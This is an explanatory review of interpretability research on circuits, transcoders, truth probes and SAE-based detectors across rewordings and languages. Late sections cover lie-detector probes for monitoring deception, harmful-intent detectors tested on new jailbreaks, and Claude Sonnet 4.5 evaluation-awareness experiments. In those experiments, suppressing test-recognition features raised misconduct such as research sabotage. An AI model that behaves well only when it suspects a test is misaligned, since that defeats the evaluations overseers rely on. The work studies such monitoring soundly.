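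The replication was therefore only a partial success. The features helped produce the right answer, but they gave a more fragmented picture than the earlier research did, probably because the CLT was trained to keep few features active at a time. A prompt that starts in 1745 would presumably activate different features from one that starts in 1711, even if GPT-2 compares the numbers in the same way. So two graphs with different features can describe the same mechanism.

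Similar caution applies to attribution graphs of addition. There is evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric relationships, but the graphs contain features that work like entries in a table, each covering particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe this as "shattering" the geometry. They also note that each graph traces one prompt and doesn't directly show the general method. They suggest merging graphs from many related prompts, which could also help when the prompts are rewordings of one question.

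### Changing the mix of training languages

Claude's graphs can't show whether shared features depend on the large share of English in the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of these models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal shares.

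Harrasse and colleagues trained the CLTs on equal amounts of activation data from each language. This avoids one possible problem with the study of grammatical features by Brinkmann and colleagues, whose SAEs had learned mostly from English. Harrasse and colleagues then gave each feature a multilingual score, using the same entropy measure as Verma and colleagues. They applied it to each language's share of the text sequences that activate the feature, and rescaled the result to run from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five).

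With every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. Another model, trained on equal amounts of the four other languages and no English, showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Multilingual features can therefore develop without English. Harrasse and colleagues call them a fundamental architectural property, which goes further than the evidence. Their four-layer models didn't show the pattern, and a high score doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, since a feature that responds to commas in every language would also score 1.

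The paper's main claim became more cautious between versions. The November 2025 version described the model's representations as nearly identical across languages, while the February 2026 revision refers to "highly similar features". The later wording fits the results better, because some of the traced circuits were mostly specific to one language. These included the circuits for predicting the small function word that follows "It was a piece" or the French "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup).

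The revision also reports that other languages share between 77% and 84% of their language-specific features with English, but these figures don't seem to fit the definition of a language-specific feature. A feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. To be specific to both French and English, a feature would need exactly half of those sequences in each, and almost no features should meet that condition.

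Harrasse and colleagues asked models trained on different mixes of languages for the opposite of "men" in all five languages. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features connecting men and women, and the model answered incorrectly. The Arabic graph for the model trained on 50% English included this group. When a model answered incorrectly, strengthening the group and suppressing features that copied "men" produced the right answer.

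This fits the idea that the Arabic prompt had failed to activate a concept the model could otherwise use. The support is limited because the researchers searched strengths up to 30 in either direction for ones that worked. The added features may also promote the word "women" directly, without using a general method for finding opposites.

Even the model trained on a balanced mixture had difficulty with Arabic. The tokenizer split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English, and the pieces rarely matched meaningful parts of words, so the early layers had to reassemble them. The model failed on the prompt "Football, cycling, baseball are all" only in Arabic, and strengthening the features for sports corrected the answer. A shared feature may therefore be missing in one language because of a problem in the steps that lead up to the concept.

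Harrasse and colleagues also found a small set of features in the last layers that were active on much of the text in a given language. Changing these features could switch the output from one language to another, much like the language swap in Claude. Unlike Claude, their small models showed no general bias towards English when the researchers compared the features' output directions with the correct word and its English translation. English may therefore be a default only in some models. The difference could be due to model size, training data or how each group measured the bias, since the two studies differ in all three.

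## Comparing circuits across paraphrased prompts

Anthropic's graphs cover one question, about "small", in three languages, and took a lot of manual work. Automatic circuit discovery lets researchers extract hundreds of circuits and compare them across wordings. Most automatic methods build circuits from the model's own attention heads and MLPs rather than learned features, so they don't need a dictionary.

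### Finding a circuit automatically

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network. Each attention head and MLP is a node, and an edge connects a component to any later one that reads its output. The aim is to find the few edges that matter for a particular task, out of 32,491 in GPT-2 small.

A common test task is subject–verb agreement. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the example "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb such as "is". This is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", calls for a plural verb. On both prompts, the researcher measures

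$$M = P(\text{singular verbs}) - P(\text{plural verbs}).$$

If $M$ is 0.3 on the clean prompt and −0.4 on the corrupted one, the circuit has to account for a difference of 0.7.

The researcher could measure each edge's contribution exactly by patching in its value from the corrupted run, but this means running the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead estimates all the effects together from slopes, much as Brinkmann and colleagues did for features. It moves the input's token vectors from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps and gives each edge $e$ the score

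$$I(e) = \left(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}.$$

Here $a_e$ is the value the edge carries, and the sum averages the slope of $M$ with respect to that value over the steps $x^k$. If the value rises by 2 and the average slope is 0.1, the score is 0.2. Averaging helps because the slope at a single step can be misleading, for instance where the effect has already levelled off.

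The researcher averages the scores over many prompts, keeps a chosen number of edges with the largest absolute scores, and removes any that no longer connect to the rest.

### Checking that the circuit works

To test a circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that remains:

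$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}.$$

In the example above, a circuit that gives $M = 0.16$ on the clean prompt has a faithfulness of 0.56/0.7 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the full model.

The faithfulness ratio becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) describe a multiple-choice question on which the full model scored −0.04, compared with −0.16 on the corrupted version. A circuit with 5,000 edges scored 0.10, which gives a faithfulness of 2.15. They propose a score between 0 and 1 that penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and this circuit gets 0.

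For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that the ratio differed from 1 by around 80 at some circuit sizes. They show that such extreme values usually come from a small denominator rather than a bad circuit. A wording that has little effect on the model's answer can therefore make a reasonable circuit look bad.

### How much circuits vary without a new wording

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that a circuit is an estimate from a sample of prompts, so researchers should report its uncertainty. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With basic attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a single slope, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When researchers keep only the top-scoring edges, small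 differences in scores can produce different circuits.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measured the similarity of circuits by the Jaccard overlap between their edges. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, choosing between names such as Mary and John, and continuing a range of years. Circuits from random resamples of the same data had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

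The first average includes the agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. For the five combinations of model and task tested both ways, the averages were 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Paraphrasing seems to have changed the circuits less than resampling did. But the two tests may have differed in more than wording. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for circuits from paraphrases.

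Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two ways of finding a circuit for the year task produced circuits with 10 and 28 edges. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet both disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

The circuits still agreed somewhat across settings. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the method. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

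### A more stable way to score edges

Some of the variation comes from how EAP-IG scores edges. It gives every step equal weight, even if an edge's value changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), which multiplies each slope by the change during that step:

$$I_{\text{CEAP}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e} \cdot \left(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^k\right).$$

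An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, one edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. A second edge rises by 1 at each step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its real effect is 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although the second has the larger real effect.

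Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits found with CEAP still differed between sentence templates. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to template, and they overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also differed by template in the name and year tasks, and in the small model Pythia-160M.

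However, many of the agreement templates are not paraphrases of each other. In "The book on the table", the verb must agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry number information from "book" to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parents", from another template, the next verb (such as "like") agrees with the last noun, and the clean and corrupted prompts differ only at that noun. The number information is already at the final token, so the model needs different edges even if it represents number the same way in both templates. This could account for much of the split.

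Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one prompt works on another. They compared two pairs of prompts. The plural version of the first pair began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second pair was "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". The circuits for the two pairs had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.126. This is low, but about ten times the overlap expected between two random circuits of those sizes.

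| Circuit used | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on the same prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The figures measure how strongly each version favours the correct verb form. The circuit from the teachers prompt still works fairly well on the senators prompt, but the circuit from the senators prompt makes the model favour the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt.

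Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can appear in unlimited templates. An intervention on a circuit found with some templates might therefore fail, or even backfire, on a new one. Their evidence supports this warning but doesn't rule out a complete circuit for a narrower set of prompts, such as true paraphrases.

### Training with fewer connections

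A model with fewer connections might have to reuse one circuit for several templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on small code models that other researchers had trained so that most weights are zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

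For the quotation-mark task, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model with similar performance. For the Python task, the overlap was 0.39 in both. As the number of non-zero weights in the sparse models fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.34 in the quotation-mark task and from 0.36 to 0.45 in the Python task. But circuits for the two tasks also became more alike, so the templates may share more edges because each edge serves more functions, not because the model has merged several methods into one.

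These circuits differ much less than the two groups in GPT-2 small. Two random sets, each containing 5.2% of the edges, would have an overlap of about 0.03, so even 0.31 reflects a lot of shared structure.

### Rewording an instruction

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of paraphrasing. It studies prompts that ask a model to rate something from 1 to 5, such as how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, or whether one sentence follows from another.

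They changed the prompts in two ways. In the first, they reworded only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In the second, they also rephrased the question and renamed the labels that introduce each text, so "Sentence:" became "Input:" and "Premise:" became "Statement A:". For comparison, they split the original data in half at random and extracted a circuit from each half. The table shows the overlap between the top 100 edges.

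| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

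On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as resampling the data did, with overlaps of 62% for rewording and 65% for resampling. The best case for rewording was inference in Qwen, where the top 200 edges overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65–70% between two halves of the data. However, rewording gave a lower overlap than resampling in four of the six rows.

A reworded prompt's score can exceed the split-half figure, which Feldhus and colleagues treat as a ceiling. The split-half figure comes from comparing two different sets of examples, each half the size of the original. The reworded prompts presumably keep all the original examples, which makes their scores less noisy.

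Renaming the labels reduced the average overlap to 42%. Circuits for different judging tasks overlap by 24–49%, so renaming the labels can change a circuit as much as switching to another task does. This may be because the model gathers information at the labels before judging the text. The method ranks edges separately for each token position, so it would be sensitive to changes at the labels.

### Edges and features that recur

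Circuits can have a low average overlap and still all share a small set of edges. Wu and Barez looked for such a set in GPT-2 small's circuits for the name task. They extracted 500-edge circuits from one prompt and from other prompts in the dataset, as well as one circuit from the average over 1,000 prompts. All of these circuits shared 66 edges, while even two random circuits of this size would share only about eight. The other prompts had different names and stories, so the shared edges are evidence of a common mechanism for the task rather than of stability under paraphrase.

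Their work on general-knowledge questions used real paraphrases written by GPT-4o. They extracted one circuit from the original question and one from each of nine paraphrases, then chose the circuit that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. With 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best circuit scored about 0.6 on their faithfulness measure. A circuit extracted from the original question alone needed 51.7% of the edges to match that score.

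A circuit found on a paraphrase can therefore work on the original even when the original's own circuit fails. This suggests that some differences between circuits come from noisy edge scores. But choosing the best of ten circuits and scoring it on the same question also favours circuits that succeed by chance. Testing the chosen circuit on another paraphrase would show how much of its success was due to chance.

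Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for a core of features instead of edges. Their method, concept-targeted attribution, builds an attribution graph that explains a probe's score rather than the model's next token. For a probe that detects toxic text, the graph shows which features contributed to the probe's toxicity score.

Researchers traced circuits for 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness). The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This comparison is somewhat biased towards finding a shared core of features, because a feature has to appear in a fair number of prompts to predict the score well.

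The recurring features also don't always represent the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative text, so it probably detects film reviews. A feature for reasoning appeared in 71 prompts, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". Two of the main toxicity features respond to particular kinds of insults and swear words, so a polite paraphrase of a toxic message might activate neither. The study doesn't test this, because its prompts for each concept were different texts rather than paraphrases of each other.

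### Measuring stability without a cutoff

Lists of top edges treat an edge just below the cutoff as absent, the same problem that affected the count of ten shared features out of 27 in Claude's graphs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids this by keeping a score for every edge. A "soft circuit" assigns each edge $e$ the average change in performance when the researcher disables it:

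$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that edge, and $L$ measures performance on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The researcher divides the task into subtasks, which could be templates, and computes a soft circuit for each. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon.$$

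$\mathscr{P}$ is a collection of ways to divide the task, $S$ is one of them, and $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn at random from $S$. $K$ measures how similar their circuits are. Sun uses rank correlation, which is 1 if the edges rank in the same order in both circuits. "inf" means that the condition must hold even for the division with the least similar circuits.

Suppose a task has three equally common templates, and the pairwise similarities between their circuits are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The two random draws pick the same template a third of the time, which gives a similarity of 1. The average is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8, and the model is stable for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.8. Under a separate definition, two circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if their similarity is at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the least similar pair, at 0.6, is not equivalent even though the average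 is 0.8.

Sun applied these definitions to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks that differed in how many digits each number had. All the circuits belonged to one family at $\alpha = 0.4$ but split into about five at $\alpha = 0.6$, so whether the model counts as having one circuit for addition still depends on the threshold. But the differences between circuits also matched differences in the model's accuracy. Putting the longer number second instead of first sometimes reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the circuits for the two orders fell into different families.

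Rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of thousands of unimportant edges as to the order of the few that matter, so two wordings could get a low score even if they use the same main edges.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about paraphrases mostly because they changed different things. In their first change, Feldhus and colleagues kept the text and its labels. Wu and colleagues used templates that could change which noun controls the verb, so more of the computation had to change. They also cite an earlier version of Méloux and colleagues' study as finding dramatically different circuits after paraphrasing. In the 2026 version, paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did.

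The studies also differ in whether they averaged over prompts. Feldhus and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues both averaged edge scores over many prompts before extracting a circuit, which smooths out the peculiarities of individual prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted each of their GPT-2 small circuits from a single prompt, but noise alone can't explain their result, because prompts within the same group had similar circuits.

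The measured overlap can also depend on the size of the circuit. For similarity judgments in Qwen, the overlap after renaming the labels was 18% for the top 50 edges and 42% for the top 200. Circuits usually share a larger proportion of their components than of their edges, because two circuits can use the same attention heads but connect them differently. In Feldhus and colleagues' tests, the circuits for relabelled prompts still shared 51–66% of their components at the 100-edge setting. However, a model has far fewer components than edges, so more of this overlap could arise by chance.

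Palit and colleagues report how often selected features recur, not how much two whole graphs overlap. If a random feature appeared in 2% of graphs, a feature ten times as common would still be missing from 80% of them. Their result is therefore compatible with low overlap between graphs.

### From different circuits to different concepts

A model can process two wordings through different circuits and still produce the same representation. Suppose it represents a plural subject by adding the vector (0, 1) to the residual stream at the final token. Attention head A adds it in one template, and head B adds it in another. The two circuits have no edges in common up to that point, but the resulting state is the same, and later components can use it in the same way.

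This explanation works best when the circuits differ early and converge later. If the model uses the shared state in the same way in both cases, the circuits should share some edges between that state and the answer. The circuits for the two groups in GPT-2 small have almost no overlap anywhere, which is evidence against a shared computation. It is much weaker evidence against a shared representation of number, since different later steps could use the same state.

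The method can also create differences by itself. The two circuits for the year task that shared three edges came from the same model and task, with only the method's settings changed. Their differences are therefore not evidence that the model has two concepts of a later year.

A circuit for the answer may also reveal little about a concept that the model represents but doesn't express. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues switched off features that appeared only in the graphs for the toxicity probe. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the next token never changed. Switching off features that appeared only in the graphs for the next token changed that token every time and reduced the toxicity score by just 0.7. So if two wordings lead to different next words, their answer circuits could differ even though the model detects toxicity the same way in both. For truthfulness,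 however, switching off the probe's features also changed the next token in 25% of cases.

Shared edges also don't establish that two prompts share a concept, because an edge is a connection that can carry many kinds of information.

Copying activations from one prompt into another tests the representation more directly. Feldhus and colleagues did this for judgments with different answer formats. They identified the components shared by the circuits for 1–5 ratings and for labels such as "Yes" and "No", then copied those components' activations from a prompt with a high rating into one that the model would normally answer negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases for inference, similarity and a test of which responses people prefer. In Gemma-3-27B, this happened in 96.8% of cases for similarity but only 0.7% for inference.

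The successes suggest that the model can use the same judgment in both formats. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the last layers, which turn the judgment into a particular label, but they acknowledge that the judgment itself could depend on the format. As a further control, copying a low rating into a prompt with a positive answer would show whether the swap carries the judgment or just makes "Yes" more likely.

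A similar swap could test the agreement templates. A researcher could learn a direction for singular and plural from prompts like "The book on the table", then patch it at the last noun of "The teachers the parents". If the model switched to a singular verb, the two templates would share a usable representation of number despite their different circuits.

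## Practical detection of a concept in unfamiliar wordings

An auditor monitoring a model for deception may not need to know which connections the model uses, as long as a detector built on some wordings also works on others. Researchers test this by training a detector on one kind of text and trying it on another. They can use the same test to compare an SAE feature directly with a simple probe.

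### How to read a failed transfer

Most of these studies score detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a detector scores two texts about smallness at 0.9 and 0.4, and two texts about other subjects at 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a text about smallness with one of the others, and the text about smallness scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

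A patching study can compare an English direction with one trained on French, and the same comparison helps explain why a probe fails to transfer:

| Trained on English, tested on French | Trained and tested on French | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The same direction carries the information in both languages |
| Fails | Works | French uses a different direction, or the English probe learned something other than the concept |
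| Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or this type of probe can't find it at this layer and token |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a September study of truth probes, recommends reporting both scores before concluding that a representation has changed.

It also shows how a probe can learn the wrong thing. Some researchers train lie detectors by comparing a model's activations under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at the rate

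$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where each $d$ is how often the model lies under that instruction. If the model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the labels agree 75% of the time. If the rates are 0% and 100%, they always agree, so the training data can't distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of instructions.

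### Truth probes on altered statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still separate true statements from false ones as the text becomes less familiar. They studied ten models from four families and altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random changes to characters.
- Punctuation: a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters.
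- Word order: "Yoda speak", as in "Much to learn, you still have".
- Negation: a grammatical change that also reverses whether the statement is true.
- Translation: machine translation into French and Spanish.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each token $u_i$ given the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

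Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether the statement is correct and measures the probability of its answer. They trained new probes on each altered version, so poor scores can't be due to a probe trained only on the original wording.

In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple facts but got worse as perplexity rose. The table shows how steeply the neural-network probe's AUC changed with perplexity in four of the models. More negative numbers mean a faster decline.

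| Model | Simple facts | Common misconceptions | Science questions | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade in every model, but none of the slopes for Gemma-3 4B is clearly different from zero. A flat slope doesn't prove that a representation is robust, because a probe that performed poorly from the start has little accuracy to lose. For this reason, they excluded Llama 3.2 1B, which started at an AUC of only 0.59, from their comparison of model sizes.

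### Whether the knowledge is missing

The results show that a statement's truth is harder to read from the final token at a particular layer when the statement is altered, but they are weaker evidence that the model no longer represents that truth. Haller and colleagues tested the altered statements at the layer that worked best for the original ones, and a model may need more layers to process a misspelled name.

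The largest Llama model gives another reason for doubt. On simple facts, the neural-network probe's performance declined much faster in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, but P(True) declined more slowly, with a slope of −0.37 instead of −0.64. If the larger model had become worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones, P(True) should have declined faster too. The probe may have missed information that the model could still use.

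Negation shows the difference between a probe that reads a concept poorly and a model that doesn't represent it. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences when Herrmann and Levinstein tested them. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated sentences and found no loss of accuracy, so the earlier failure came from the probes. By contrast, translation sharply reduced AUC even with new probes, although it hardly changed perplexity. Errors by the translation system could account for some of the drop in AUC.

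None of the five changes is an ordinary paraphrase. Haller and colleagues explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough. Two other studies did test paraphrases, with very different results.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction for honesty with a nearly perfect AUC on the original questions. After the researchers replaced words with synonyms, changed the sentence structure or translated the questions into another language and back, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. By contrast, a probe for correct answers in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

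The second test was much easier because it only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the same answer. The honesty study changed the questions themselves, but its scores come from the original direction, so they don't show whether a new probe could have recovered the information.

### SAE detectors and linear probes

There was good reason to expect SAE features to transfer better than linear probes. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A detector built from a few features with clear meanings should have fewer chances to fit accidental patterns.

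Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To build each detector, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. For each task, they then chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus the SAE detector. With plenty of data, they chose the SAE detector for 14 tasks, but average performance on new examples was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. SAE detectors also didn't help on average when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

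Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE detectors on eight tasks that used different kinds of text for training and testing, and the detectors often transferred worse than the linear probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Removing less relevant features from the detector improved its AUC by only 0.024, so relying on accidental patterns wasn't the main problem.

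In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors of harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. The test set came from different sources than the training set and included new jailbreaks (additions meant to get around a model's safeguards). It also included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as finding synonyms for its key words, so a detector that relied on alarming words would make mistakes.

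The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features did not separate even the training examples well. Detectors using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations lost only 0.0018 in AUC on familiar test data, but 0.048 on the new data, where the wording was different.

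The linear probe's success is good evidence that the model's activations encode information about harmful intent in a way that is consistent across wordings. It doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent, because a probe can combine many separate clues. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, or that the SAEs may have failed to learn it. In either case, an SAE detector's failure on a new wording is weak evidence that the model lacks a shared representation.

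Comparing SAE detectors with weak baselines can hide this problem. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE detectors use every token while standard probes used only the last, the SAE detectors did better on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When standard probes could also combine information from several tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

### Discovery and practical tasks

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. In a detection task, the researcher already knows the concept and can collect labelled examples, which gives a linear probe an advantage. SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A standard probe can predict clicks, but it doesn't produce a list of possible explanations.

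In line with this argument, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for detecting harmful requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset both with an SAE and with an ordinary probe, in the latter case by looking at the text on which the probe scored highest. SAEs may therefore be more convenient for discovery, but they aren't the only option.

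SAEs and probes could be used together to study rewordings. For example, an SAE could suggest that a model treats Serbian and English texts about a topic differently, and a probe could then test whether the activations differ in that way.

After these results, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) described a wider change in the Google DeepMind team's approach. The team now tries to measure its progress on "proxy tasks", practical problems with a clear test of success, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nanda recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting and probes, and designing new ones only if these fail.

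This approach makes it harder to mistake a persuasive feature label for a useful result, as the "living room" example shows. But a detector trained on both English and French can still succeed by using a separate representation of the concept for each language. That may be fine for an auditor who monitors only those two languages, but the detector's success in them gives little reason to expect it to work in Serbian.

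### Whether Claude recognises a test

Developers also use these tools to check models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 safety report, investigates evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, Claude often wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude also had an internal representation of being tested, and whether that representation affected its behaviour.

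Four SAE features of interest were more active on these scenarios in the final model than in an early version. One responds to false or made-up claims, one to fiction, one to text that seems machine-generated, and one to discussions of AI safety and related online communities.

These descriptions fit how test prompts look at least as well as they fit a belief about being tested. For example, the feature for machine-generated text also responds to boilerplate and nonsense, so it might activate on a real but badly written company email and not on a convincing test.

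To see whether such representations affect behaviour, Anthropic suppressed these four features, six related ones and four directions derived from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted a "fictional scenario" with a "real scenario". Without any intervention, Claude never misbehaved on the 100 prompts and mentioned being tested in more than 80% of cases. Suppressing any of the features or directions made such statements less common. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misconduct, to at most 8–9%.

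As a control, the researchers changed ten random features by the same amount. This had a smaller effect on Claude's statements and caused no misconduct, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the main result. But a suppressed direction could combine suspicion with something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic considers this less likely but can't rule it out.

The effect also depended on the scenario. Misconduct rose to a few percent in a test of research sabotage but stayed at zero in one involving financial crimes. In 1,000 responses that an earlier version of the model produced without intervention, the features only weakly predicted misconduct. The features seem to influence behaviour a little, but the experiments don't show whether they represent a belief about being tested or a general reaction to suspicious text.

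A fairer test would vary the two separately. In a discussion started by Tim Hua, who has run similar experiments, a reader suggested writing an artificial test that closely resembles each of a set of real user requests. Hua doubted that current open-weight models could tell such pairs apart. He also pointed out that similar interventions on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, made it mention testing less often but hardly changed its rate of misconduct. Results for one model's features may therefore not apply to a later one.

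### Emotion concepts without emotion words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) separate meaning from wording more carefully in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

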